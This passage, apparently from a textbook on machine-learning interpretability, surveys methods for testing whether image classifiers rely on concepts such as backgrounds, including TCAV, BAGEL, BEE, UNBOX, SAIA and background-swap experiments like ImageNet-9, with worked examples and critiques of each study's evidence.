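An investigator who suspects that a classifier uses sand to recognise turtles can test this directly, without waiting for sand to appear in an explanation. Several methods start from a concept, or search for one, and measure how the trained network responds to it. Some test only whether the network represents the concept, while others come closer to testing whether the network relies on it.

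### TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To test for sand, for example, the investigator chooses a layer and computes a concept vector v there in the usual way, from pictures of sand and a set of random pictures, so that v points towards sand. The investigator can choose the concept after the network has been trained.

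TCAV then measures how the score for "turtle" changes as the activations move in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) stands for the activations that photograph x produces in the chosen layer, and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into the turtle score. The gradient ∇h gives the effect of a small change in each activation on that score. The TCAV score is the share of turtle photographs for which S(x) is positive.

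As an invented example, take a layer with two activations and a sand vector of (0.6, 0.8).

| Turtle photograph | Gradient of the turtle score | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (3, −1) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| 5 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Moving the first photograph's activations by 0.1 towards sand would raise its turtle score by about 0.2.

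A vector fitted to meaningless pictures could also score 0.8 by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore compute many vectors for the same concept, each with a different set of random pictures, and check whether the scores differ clearly from 0.5.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists "Which concept mattered more?" among the questions behind the method. The TCAV score answers that question poorly because it depends only on the sign of each photograph's sensitivity to a concept, not its size. Photographs 1 and 4 count equally, although the class score is ten times as sensitive to sand in photograph 1. If a layer feeds directly into the class scores through fixed weights, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

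TCAV provides some evidence of reliance because it measures how the class score responds to small changes in the activations. But removing the sand from a real photograph might change the activations much more, and in other directions. A vector that partly encodes the sea behind the sand could also produce a positive score.

### Linear probes and BAGEL

*Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina et al., 2025) presents BAGEL, a tool that compares the concepts in a dataset with those in a network trained on it. CLIP labels each photograph in the dataset with concepts from a list. The share of class y's photographs labeled with concept c is p_data(c|y).

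BAGEL tests the network with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a concept from a layer's activations. It averages each channel over the whole picture, which reduces each layer to one list of numbers but loses the concept's position. A logistic regression learns to predict CLIP's label for the concept from this list. BAGEL then averages the predicted probability of concept c over all photographs of class y to get p_model(c|y), with a separate value for each layer.

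BAGEL compares the two figures in two ways. The first turns each figure into a yes or no, normally at a threshold of 50%, and computes an F1 score for the agreement. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which keeps the sizes:

JS = √[½ KL(p_data ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_model ‖ m)]

where m is the average of the two distributions and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose CLIP finds forest in 30% of wolf photographs and the probe's average is 60%. The threshold then produces a disagreement, and the divergence for forest, treated as present or absent, is about 0.21. Identical figures would give 0. With 51% and 99%, by contrast, the threshold would register perfect agreement.

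Chorna and colleagues tried BAGEL on networks that tell huskies from wolves. In the last block of one network, DenseNet121, "forest", "mountain" and "wood" were above the threshold, although they were below it in the data. The researchers suggest that the network associates these surroundings with one of the classes, perhaps wolves, because it overfitted to the scenes in its training photographs.

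The weighting used to train the probes offers another explanation. Photographs that contain a rare concept get extra weight, so that photographs with and without the concept count equally overall. If a layer held no information about forests, a probe trained this way would predict about a 50% chance of a forest in every photograph, however rare forests were. A concept could therefore reach the threshold even if the network had not exaggerated it.

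They also compared BAGEL with TCAV and a sparse autoencoder, the type of network that ConceptScope uses to find concepts. For each dataset, they took the five concepts most biased towards one class and measured each method's recall, the share of these five that it recovered. The table shows their results averaged over eight networks, using the best block of each.

| Dataset | BAGEL, F1 | BAGEL, JS | TCAV | Sparse autoencoder |
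|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Cats and dogs, with a planted colour bias | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Styles of building | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

BAGEL with F1 does best on huskies and wolves, but TCAV beats it on three of the five datasets. Neither version of BAGEL is reliably better than the other.

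The design of the comparison also favours BAGEL. A method scores 1.00 if it lists the concepts that are common in the data, so counting them would be enough, without any network. If a network ignored one of the five concepts, TCAV would lose marks for correctly leaving it out. Chorna and colleagues say that they don't regard the highest recall as proof of the best method, and that these biases are not guaranteed to affect the network.

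The BAGEL paper also acknowledges that finding a concept in a network does not show that the network uses it to decide. BAGEL therefore tests what a network represents. It may be most useful when a concept is common in the data but a probe cannot read it from any layer. The network is then less likely to rely on that concept, although a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

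### Class weights that drift towards the scene

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) presents BEE, a method for searching for concepts in the weights that produce the final answer. Earlier versions called the method ConceptDrift and WASP.

CLIP's text and image embeddings are comparable, so Păduraru and colleagues can add one linear layer to CLIP and start each class's weight vector at the embedding of the class name. The score for class k is the dot product of its weight vector wₖ and the image's embedding. Training then adjusts the vectors to fit the training images. If many images of fire trucks include firefighters, the "fire truck" vector also tends to move towards the embedding of "firefighter".

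To find such cases, the researchers caption the training images, extract phrases from the captions and use a language model and a dictionary to remove phrases related to any class. They score each remaining, class-neutral phrase c by

s(k, c) = wₖ · M(c) − min over all classes j of wⱼ · M(c)

where M(c) is CLIP's embedding of the phrase. Suppose the dot products of "firefighter" with the vectors for "fire truck", "peafowl" and "lobster" are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02. Its score for "fire truck" is 0.28. If "outdoors" has dot products of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.26, its score is only 0.04, because it barely favours one class over another.

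Subtracting the minimum is a weak safeguard with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because a phrase that matches 500 classes well and one badly will score high for all 500. The formula also uses only the final weights. "Firefighter" and "fire truck" are related in meaning, so their embeddings are probably close before training begins, and a high score does not by itself show that ImageNet caused the link. Subtracting the similarity at the start would isolate the drift during training.

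Each class score is a dot product, so its gradient is wₖ, and wₖ · M(c) is TCAV's S(x) with the concept direction taken from a phrase instead of example pictures. It measures how the class score would change if a picture's embedding moved in that direction. The presence of real firefighters may not move the embedding that way, which Păduraru and colleagues tested with an image generator. They generated 1,000 pictures for each description, checked them by hand and gave them to a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet.

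| Animal | Added to the picture | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Wrong class predicted by BEE | Share given that class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firefighters | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck | 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword | 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster | 37.2% |

The classifier never chose any of the three wrong classes for pictures without the added concept. The peafowl result is strong evidence that the classifier relies on the added concept, because a smaller or partly hidden bird might explain the drop in accuracy but not why almost all the answers became "fire truck". The other two results are weaker evidence. The classifier gave more than half of the pictures with shrimp and pasta neither the dog's label nor "American lobster", and some of those answers may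 have been correct, since ImageNet has classes for plates and carbonara.

The firefighters also misled networks trained without CLIP. Accuracy on the peafowl pictures fell from 100% to 30.1% for a ResNet50 and to 81.5% for Swin-B, a transformer. Păduraru and colleagues take this as a sign that the link comes mostly from ImageNet rather than from CLIP's earlier training, though they say they cannot formally separate the two. The source matters when investigating dataset bias because a link inherited from CLIP would not be a reason to change the ImageNet photographs.

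### Gradients from the classifier's mistakes

BEE's candidates are phrases, but some visual features have no convenient name. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) avoids words by factorising a network's activations into concept vectors, as CRAFT does. It then uses the network's mistakes to identify the vectors that represent spurious features. The method does not change the network, and the only labels it needs are the correct classes of a separate set of photographs, the audit set.

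A waterbird that the network mistakes for a landbird still has its bill and webbed feet, so what the photograph lacks is probably water. A landbird that the network mistakes for a waterbird probably has water behind it. For each mistake, Vitry and colleagues calculate how to change the activations a to reduce the loss L:

a′ = a − d∇L(a)

where d is the size of the step. They express both a and a′ as amounts of each concept and check which concepts the step has switched on or off. A concept's bias score is the average of two figures: the net share of missed waterbirds in which the step switches the concept on, and the net share of false waterbirds in which it switches the concept off.

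This table uses invented figures for the class "waterbird".

| Concept | Active in missed waterbirds, before and after | Active in false waterbirds, before and after | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 10%, 80% | 90%, 30% | 0.65 |
| Bill | 70%, 90% | 30%, 10% | 0.20 |

Water exceeds the researchers' cut-off of 0.55, but the bill does not. The reasoning is weaker when the bird is hard to see. A classifier may miss a waterbird because reeds hide its bill, and the step would then add both the bill and the water.

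On Waterbirds, the most typical image patches for concepts above the cut-off were on average more than 80% background. To test whether the network relied on the flagged concepts, Vitry and colleagues subtracted them from each test image's activations and ran the rest of the network. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. They did the same on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, and Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour usually matches the digit.

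| Worst-group accuracy | Original network | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the network relied on background concepts, since removing them improved its answers and removing random concepts did not. The CelebA comparison is less certain because the results of random removal varied widely between runs. On Colored MNIST, removing the flagged concepts made the network's answers worse. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape overlap so much in that network that subtracting one also removes part of the other.

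The method can also raise false alarms. In networks trained on randomly coloured digits, it still flagged between one and two concepts on average, and removing them reduced worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the audit set. The claim that the method needs no bias labels also needs qualifying, because the researchers chose 0.55 after checking scores against the known bias, using bird outlines on Waterbirds and digit colours.

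### Searching with generated images

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches for a description of a class when an investigator can only send pictures to the classifier and read the probabilities it returns, without access to gradients or activations. An image generator turns a description into a picture, the classifier returns a probability for the chosen class, and a pair of language-model agents revises the description according to whether the probability rose or fell. The search can run for 1,000 rounds of 15 seconds each, or about four hours for one class.

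UNBOX then takes individual words from the successful descriptions, generates a picture from each word alone and keeps the five words with the highest probabilities. For a ResNet50, pictures of water, waves and sea animals often triggered the class "snorkel", and the class "daisy" responded to the vegetation behind the flower.

If a classifier gives "snorkel" a high probability for a picture without a snorkel, that is direct evidence that it relies on the scene, at least for generated pictures. But Carnemolla and colleagues count a description as successful once the probability reaches 1%, which is ten times what an even spread over 1,000 classes would give but far too low for the classifier to choose "snorkel". The generator may also add things the description doesn't mention, such as a diver in a picture of waves, so someone has to check the pictures as well as the descriptions.

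The researchers evaluated UNBOX by measuring how close its words were in meaning to the true class names. The similarity was 0.64 for the ResNet50 and 0.49 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.03 for random words. They add that a low similarity may reflect a biased classifier rather than a poor description. That is reasonable for a single class, but it means this measure cannot distinguish a failed search from a successful discovery of bias.

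On Waterbirds, the researchers used a different procedure. A vision-language model described the pictures that scored well, and UNBOX ranked the descriptions by frequency. This produced "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. However, birds sit on branches in many pictures, so "branch" might have been frequent even if the classifier ignored it. A follow-up test provides stronger support. The researchers used the words to sort the training images into groups, then retrained the classifier with extra emphasis on the worst group. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, close to the 89.9% they list for the same kind of training with the true groups.

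Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, have a language model run the search by designing its own experiments. The agent, SAIA, proposes a feature that the classifier may depend on, generates or edits pictures to test it, and revises the idea. Before finishing, it must predict the classifier's behaviour on two new sets of pictures that both contain the target object, only one of which contains the suspected feature. If the scores don't differ enough, the agent starts another round, up to ten in total. Because both sets contain the target, this tests reliance more carefully than UNBOX's search for whatever scores highest.

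Li and colleagues built 130 artificial classifiers with known dependencies to check SAIA's conclusions. One detects birds but lowers its score when there is no beach. They gave a language model the true dependency and two descriptions, one from SAIA and the other from one of three simpler methods. The model judged SAIA's description closer about 60% of the time, a real but modest improvement over the 50% that would mean no difference.

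SAIA had more trouble when a classifier depended on two features. When the classifier required both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA identified both in four out of five cases. When either feature was enough, it identified both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. Real classifiers may be closer to the second type, since each piece of evidence in the cow and camel calculation adds to the score on its own.

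SAIA also reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The reliance on crosswalks is more serious, because pedestrians are visible without one and a self-driving car needs to detect people who cross elsewhere. Nothing about a person's body shows that they are a teacher, so the classroom may be the best evidence in the picture.

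### When the list omits the real cue

TCAV and BAGEL can only test concepts that someone has listed. BAGEL's published list for huskies and wolves contains only features of the animals, such as yellow eyes and bushy tails. A search with that list could not have returned "forest", so the researchers must have used other concepts for that result.

An incomplete list of concepts can also lead to the wrong one. Suppose a network recognises huskies by snow, and the list includes sleds but not snow. Most pictures of sleds show snow, so the sled vector might have a cosine of 0.6 with the snow direction. If the husky score rises at a rate of 2 in the snow direction and doesn't change in any perpendicular direction, its sensitivity to sleds is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in every photograph. The TCAV score for sleds is therefore 1, even though the network does not use sleds. Removing the sled photographs would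 leave most of the problem in place.

BEE builds its list from captions, which often leave out the background, as Choi and Lim found with BLIP-2. Its filter can also remove real cues. For example, it would discard "lakeside" as a possible cue for ducks because "lakeside" is itself an ImageNet class.

Methods that discover their own concepts have different gaps. The factorisation that Vitry and colleagues use can find only features that appear in the audit photographs, and the bias score needs enough mistakes to work with. The method also has difficulty with features that have no single location. On CelebA, the flagged concepts covered partial signs of gender, such as hair length and eye make-up, but none matched gender closely.

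UNBOX has trouble with features that are hard to describe. It failed on the class "howler monkey", whose photographs often contain dense foliage with subtle textures, because changes in wording hardly affected the probability. SAIA depends on its language model to propose what to test, which is a weakness because investigators most need help finding unexpected biases. It did worse on artificial classifiers with unusual dependencies, such as one that detects aprons only on men, and Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's priors limited the hypotheses it generated.

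A negative result from any of these methods therefore applies only to the concepts it tested. Replacing the whole background would also test cues that nobody had thought of, but it would not show which of them the classifier was using.

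## Experiments that remove the object or change the background

Editing photographs lets an experimenter directly test how much a classifier relies on the scene. The experimenter can erase the turtle, leave the beach, and measure how often the classifier still predicts the right class, which is called background-only accuracy. The experimenter can also paste the same turtle onto different backgrounds and compare the classifier's answers on these composites to see how much the scene affects its answers. But editing leaves traces, such as rough outlines and mismatched lighting, so the experimenter has to separate their effect from that of the new scene.

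### ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a set of edited photographs that later experiments started from. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, with 450 test photographs each, and called the result ImageNet-9. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They then made seven altered versions of the photographs.

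| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black box in its place | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Box filled with repeated strips of background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette in its place | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random photograph of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a photograph of a random class |
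| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a photograph of the next class on the list |

Networks trained only on the versions without objects reached about 40–50% accuracy, both on new images without objects and on the original photographs. The backgrounds therefore carry a good deal of information about the class, but this result doesn't show that networks trained on the original photographs rely on it.

Networks trained on whole photographs also classified some of the empty scenes correctly. On Only-BG-T, five networks trained on the nine broad classes scored 42–46%, and five networks trained on all of ImageNet scored 12–21%.

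To measure reliance on the background with the object in view, Xiao and colleagues compared accuracy on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, so the background gap is 6 points. The total drop from the originals to Mixed-Rand is 20 points, but much of it probably comes from the cutting and pasting, because accuracy falls by 14 points even when the new background comes from the right class.

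This gap may be slightly too small. The broad class "bird" includes both ducks and owls, so a duck in Mixed-Same may end up in a forest, and part of the 14 points could come from the mismatched scene. The gap is still a safer measure than a comparison with untouched photographs. Waterbirds also avoids comparing pasted images with untouched ones, because every bird in it is pasted, whether or not its background matches.

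The gap was 6–14 points for the five ImageNet networks and 13–22 points for the five trained on nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations for this difference but left it unexplained. Training a network to separate 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding training photographs barely changed it.

They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class. A search like this can succeed often even if each background rarely works. If 450 backgrounds each independently fooled the classifier on one object in 400, at least one would succeed for about 68% of objects. Some real backgrounds were far more effective, and the best insect background made the classifier answer "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects. The 87.5% measures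 how vulnerable a classifier is to someone who can choose the background. Its error rate on objects in unusual places that weren't chosen to fool it would be much lower.

They also estimate that a network trained on ImageNet-9 needs the background to classify about 35% of the images, counting those where it got the original right but the Mixed-Rand version wrong. This probably overstates the need, because a network can also fail on a composite when the new scene is misleading or the cut-out is poor. It might easily recognise the same object on a plain background.

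Covering an object with a box still leaves a clue to its class, because the box shows how big the object was. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on the background-only images. Inpainting, in which a neural network fills the hole with invented scenery, would hide the box, but Xiao and colleagues decided against it because an inpainting network may have learned the same associations as the classifier. For example, it might fill a gap in a flower by painting an insect there.

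### Increasing the mismatch step by step

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, used inpainting and had a person check each result. They manually selected the area to remove, repeated poor fills and discarded scenes that still looked wrong. Their dataset, ImageNet-OOC1k, came out in November 2026 and has 1,137 empty scenes made from ImageNet's validation photographs. Nature appears in 558 scenes, 533 show places such as roads, tables and rooms, and 46 fit neither group.

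On the empty scenes, six representative models predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% by chance among 1,000 classes. The best of all 35 models tested had the class among its top five predictions about 40% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from traces of the object that a visual check would miss, such as a shadow outside the filled area.

About 25% of the wrong guesses fell among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, 8.9 times the share that the researchers found after shuffling the labels. Others described what was left in the picture, such as "seashore" for a coast or "valley" for mountains, and were close to correct for a scene with the object removed.

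Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects back into 260 of the scenes, using up to four cut-outs from each of 918 classes, which produced 953,862 composites. They wanted to know how accuracy changes as the object and the scene become less related. To measure this, they gave each scene the class of the object they had removed from it and calculated the distance D between that class and the pasted object's class. D is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two classes' weight vectors in a classifier's last layer, the same formula as for concept distinctiveness. Classes that look alike tend to have weight vectors that point in similar directions, so a scene that once held a hen is close to objects from other bird classes. The researchers put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them.

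Accuracy fell steadily with distance. From the 25 nearest classes to the 25 farthest, the 35 models lost 9 to 19 percentage points, with an average loss of 14.5. The drop appeared in convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP.

The nearest and farthest composites might also differ in ways unrelated to the scene. Bersch and colleagues checked 18 properties, including the object's size, position and outline, and none varied much with distance. The most important, the area of the box around the object, could account for about 0.4 points of the 14.5-point fall. They then fitted a regression that controlled for placement, size, and differences in difficulty between scenes and between cut-outs, which reduced the average fall to 9.9 points. Nearly a third of the original fall therefore came from something other than distance, mostly differences between cut-outs, but every model still showed a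 decline. Adding measures of how sharply the object's edge stood out from the scene made almost no difference.

### Scenes where accuracy rises

Accuracy falls steadily with distance when averaged over scenes, but not in every scene. For each of the 260 scenes, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between distance and accuracy, where −1 means accuracy falls at every step and 1 means it rises at every step.

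| Correlation between distance and accuracy | Scenes |
|---|---|
| −0.5 or below | 129 |
| Between −0.5 and 0 | 55 |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | 51 |
| Above 0.5 | 25 |

In 76 scenes, or 29%, accuracy tended to rise as the object became less related to the scene. Some of these rises may be small, because a rank correlation measures how consistently accuracy moves in one direction, not how far. Scenes with a strong fall mostly showed nature, while weak falls and rises were more common in places people had built or furnished.

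Bersch and colleagues hypothesise that a forest or a sea creates stronger expectations about what belongs there than a room does. Another possible reason is that the nearest classes are also the easiest to confuse. If a typewriter replaces a computer keyboard on a desk, the scene supports "typewriter", but it also supports "keyboard", and the two objects look alike. A pineapple in the same place is harder to confuse because it doesn't look like anything usually found on a desk.

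### Is the distance measure circular?

The experiment uses a distance that comes from classifiers' weights to predict classifiers' errors, so the distance and the errors could be related by construction. Suppose the activations for a composite are the sum of a part from the object and a part from the scene. Suppose also that all weight vectors have length 1, and that the scene's part has size r and points along the weight vector of the scene's own class. The scene then adds r to the score of its own class and r(1 − D) to the score of the object's class, where D is the distance between the two classes. It therefore favours its own class by rD, which grows with the distance.

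So we should expect accuracy to fall in any classifier in which scenes activate their usual classes. The fall confirms that scenes do this even with another object in view, but it is weaker evidence of how accuracy depends on relatedness in the everyday sense.

Bersch and colleagues checked this in several ways. The eight tested models whose weights helped to define the distance lost 15.4 points on average, while 21 models from unrelated families lost 13.3, so the fall is not limited to the models used to define the distance. They also built new distances from three networks trained on unlabelled photographs (DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE) by training a single layer on top of each to recognise the ImageNet classes. They also tried measures that don't depend on learning to separate classes.

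| How the distance was measured | Average fall in accuracy, nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Weights of ten ImageNet classifiers | 14.5 points |
| Class layer trained on MAE | 12.5 points |
| Class layer trained on DINOv2 | 10.2 points |
| Class layer trained on DINOv1 | 8.1 points |
| Visual similarity of example photographs, using DINOv2 | Rise of 2.2 points |

Accuracy also did not fall steadily with distance under two other measures. When distance was measured between class names in CLIP's text embeddings, accuracy fell at first and then recovered. When it was measured in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings, accuracy followed a U shape.

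The checks rule out the worry that each model was being compared with itself. But all the measures that produce a steady fall come from layers trained to separate ImageNet's classes using its labels, so they may reflect the dataset's associations between objects and scenes. For example, a classifier that uses water to recognise ducks might place ducks closer to fish for that reason. The result is best read as a fall along the distances that classifiers learn, and nobody has yet tested whether those distances match human judgements.

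### Object evidence that is present and still loses

When a classifier gets a composite wrong, it may have failed to detect the object, or it may have detected the object and still given another answer. To distinguish these cases, Bersch and colleagues looked inside ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides each image into 196 patches. The network bases its answer on an additional unit, the CLS token, which gathers information from the patches. They applied the network's final classification step to each patch separately to see which class each patch's activations favoured.

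They sorted 75,000 composites by whether the network's answer was right and by how many patches predicted the object. They called a case "found but lost" if the answer was wrong even though at least 20 patches predicted the object. These cases made up 14.1% of the composites and about a third of the network's errors, since it was right on 57.2%.

In a typical found-but-lost case, about 54 patches predicted the object's class at the end of processing, compared with 142 when the network was right with strong support and 3 or 4 when it missed the object. The correct class was among the top five predictions 98.7% of the time and was usually second. In the last stage, the patches moved further towards the object's class while the CLS token moved away from it.

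To test whether the information was recoverable, the researchers wrote a rule that swaps the first and second answers if their scores are close, the patches supporting the second answer are more tightly clustered, and the two classes are not close relatives. The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost cases and 428 other errors but made 456 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 5.7 points. This figure is probably too high because they chose the thresholds on the same images. Applied unchanged to four other transformers, the rule gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points.

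In these cases the network encodes the object but gives a different answer, which illustrates that a network can represent information without relying on it. But, as in Huang and Chang's experiment, information that researchers can read from a patch may not affect the answer, so the patch readings don't prove that the scene outweighed the object. They also don't explain most of the fall in accuracy with distance, since the errors that increased most were those in which few patches were read as the object.

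### The hardest pairing of objects and backgrounds

Li's search, published in November 2026, shows which combinations of object and background are hardest to classify. Li paired eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background, all from MS-COCO photographs, and made 100 composites for each of the 64 pairs. Every object has the same size and position, and every background is a crop in which one material, such as grass or sea, covers at least 90% of the area.

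The 40 classifiers had learned ImageNet's classes, so Li added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes that belong to each kind of object and took the kind with the highest total as the answer. He also tested the objects on a plain grey background. The table shows how much some backgrounds changed average accuracy compared with grey, for the half of the classifiers he used to choose the hardest pairing.

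| Object | Sky | Clouds | Grass | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | −5.5 | −4.2 | −44.1 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −1.3 | −18.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −8.0 | −23.9 | −23.7 | −13.5 |
| Dog | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 |
| Train | −2.1 | −1.8 | −3.6 | −3.8 | +1.3 |

A pairing gives each object one background and uses no background twice. There are 8! = 40,320 possible pairings, and Li picked the one with the lowest total. It puts airplanes on buildings, trucks on the sea, cats on grass, buses on concrete walls, horses on snow, trains on trees, cars on clouds and dogs on the sky.

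The worst of 40,320 pairings will look bad partly by chance. On the photographs Li used for the search, the held-out classifiers scored 7.4 points lower on this pairing than on random ones, but after allowing for the size of the search, he could be confident only of a fall of 1.3 points. He therefore repeated the test on 1,600 new photographs, and accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.7%, as described earlier. On a third set, it fell by 7.1 points. The full search may have been unnecessary, since the hardest of just 200 random pairings lowered accuracy by almost as much.

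Two pairings of object and background, one with airplanes and one with trucks, account for about 70% of the total fall in accuracy. On the new photographs, accuracy was 22.9 points lower for the airplane pairing and 13.9 points lower for the truck pairing than on random backgrounds. With airplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea excluded, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points, with a lower bound of 0.6. Accuracy for cars was slightly higher on clouds than on their average background.

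Only 2% of COCO's truck photographs show the sea, but 37% of its airplane photographs show a building, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the worst cell. One likely reason is that buildings are even more common with the competing answers, appearing in 69% of bus photographs and 61% of car photographs, so a building is evidence for a bus over an airplane. Another is that an airport terminal usually takes up a small part of an airplane photograph, whereas Li's building fills the frame.

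The background hardly affected how well the classifiers recognised dogs. ImageNet has 118 classes that count as dogs in this test and only one that counts as an airplane. A classifier that confuses two breeds is still right, and even one that spread its probability evenly over the 1,000 classes would give "dog" 11.8% and "airplane" 0.1%. The number of classes can't fully explain the result, because recognition of trains also changed little and trains have only one class. The classifiers may have seldom recognised trains on grey, which would leave little accuracy to lose.

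### Checking for the effect of pasting

To control for the effect of pasting, Li pasted each of the 800 objects back onto its own background and compared the classifiers' answers with those for the untouched pictures. He excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8. On the new photographs, 14 of the 20 held-out classifiers passed this check, and the figures of 50.3% and 43.7% are averages over those 14.

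The control has two gaps. It measures only the net change, so a classifier that lost 50 right answers and gained 50 others would pass. It also pastes the object where its edges match the surrounding colours, which is easier than pasting a truck onto the sea. Li's other checks partly fill these gaps. The fall was 6.2 points with the cut-outs' edges blurred, 6.8 with the cut-outs trimmed by one pixel, and 6.5 with all 20 classifiers included. The random pairings also use the same cut-outs and background crops as the hardest pairing, so a rough outline lowers both scores. A particular object could still blend badly with a particular background, a problem that Bersch and colleagues also acknowledge in their composites.

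### Classifiers built from image generators

All the classifiers so far turn a picture directly into scores for the classes. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, tested a different kind in July 2026. A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step, guided by a written description. To use it as a classifier, a program adds noise to a photograph and has the model predict that noise once for each class, with the class named in the description. The answer is the class with the lowest average error,

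E(c) = average of ‖ε − ε̂(z, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise that the program added, ε̂ is the model's prediction, z is the noisy picture, t is the noise level and c is the description.

Fathi and colleagues compared a classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2 to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that processes descriptions in the same way. They used photographs from 20 classes with six kinds of background.

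| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Generated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Generated from a caption of the photograph | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Altered to conflict in colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Altered to conflict in texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The diffusion classifier lost 14.7 points with conflicting colours and 19.1 with conflicting textures, while OpenCLIP lost 5.5 and 7.4. Fathi and colleagues summarise OpenCLIP's loss as about 2 points, which doesn't match their own figures. The contrast is clearer with the background removed, when the diffusion classifier lost 10 points and OpenCLIP lost less than half a point.

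They attribute the difference to summing the error over the whole picture, so a background that fills most of the frame contributes most of the total. Their error maps do show more error on the background than on the object. But any error that is the same for every description cancels out when the program compares classes. The background affects the answer only if the description changes how well the model predicts the noise there, for example if "turtle" helps it reconstruct sand. A large error on the background is therefore weaker evidence of its influence than the fall in accuracy when the background changes.

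Both classifiers scored higher with backgrounds generated from the class name than on real photographs. The image generator had presumably produced scenery typical of the class, or even added parts of the object. Xiao and colleagues avoided inpainting because of this risk.

### Backgrounds with nothing in them

A background can bias a classifier only if it differs between classes. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) describe a collection of 3.1 million photographs whose backgrounds hardly differ. They dropped food and other small items through an industrial sorting machine and photographed each one in mid-air against a constant blue light. One of their tasks is to separate seven classes related to almonds, with about 9,400 training and 2,700 test photographs. The photographs contain no scenery, such as a beach or a kitchen, that a network could learn to associate with a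 class.

The images of almonds on a blue background are a useful comparison for ImageNet, where classifiers score far above chance even when the object is removed from the scene. Erasing the almonds should leave only blue, so a classifier's accuracy should be close to chance.

A plain background doesn't remove every non-target cue. Krumpl and colleagues photographed one class at a time, so slight changes in lighting between sessions could make the lighting differ by class. They also cropped the pictures to between 256 and 1,024 pixels, depending on the largest object expected in each class. After resizing, classes with different crop sizes could differ in sharpness, much as Saleknia and Sabokrou found for whole collections. Training a network on only the blue corners of the pictures would reveal most of these cues.

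### Do stronger classifiers depend less on the background?

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks are better at guessing the class from the background alone, but lose less accuracy when the object is visible and the background changes. The table gives their figures for the five networks trained on ImageNet. The last column shows the error rate on Mixed-Rand divided by the error rate on Mixed-Same.

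| Accuracy on ImageNet | Background only | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 1.45 |
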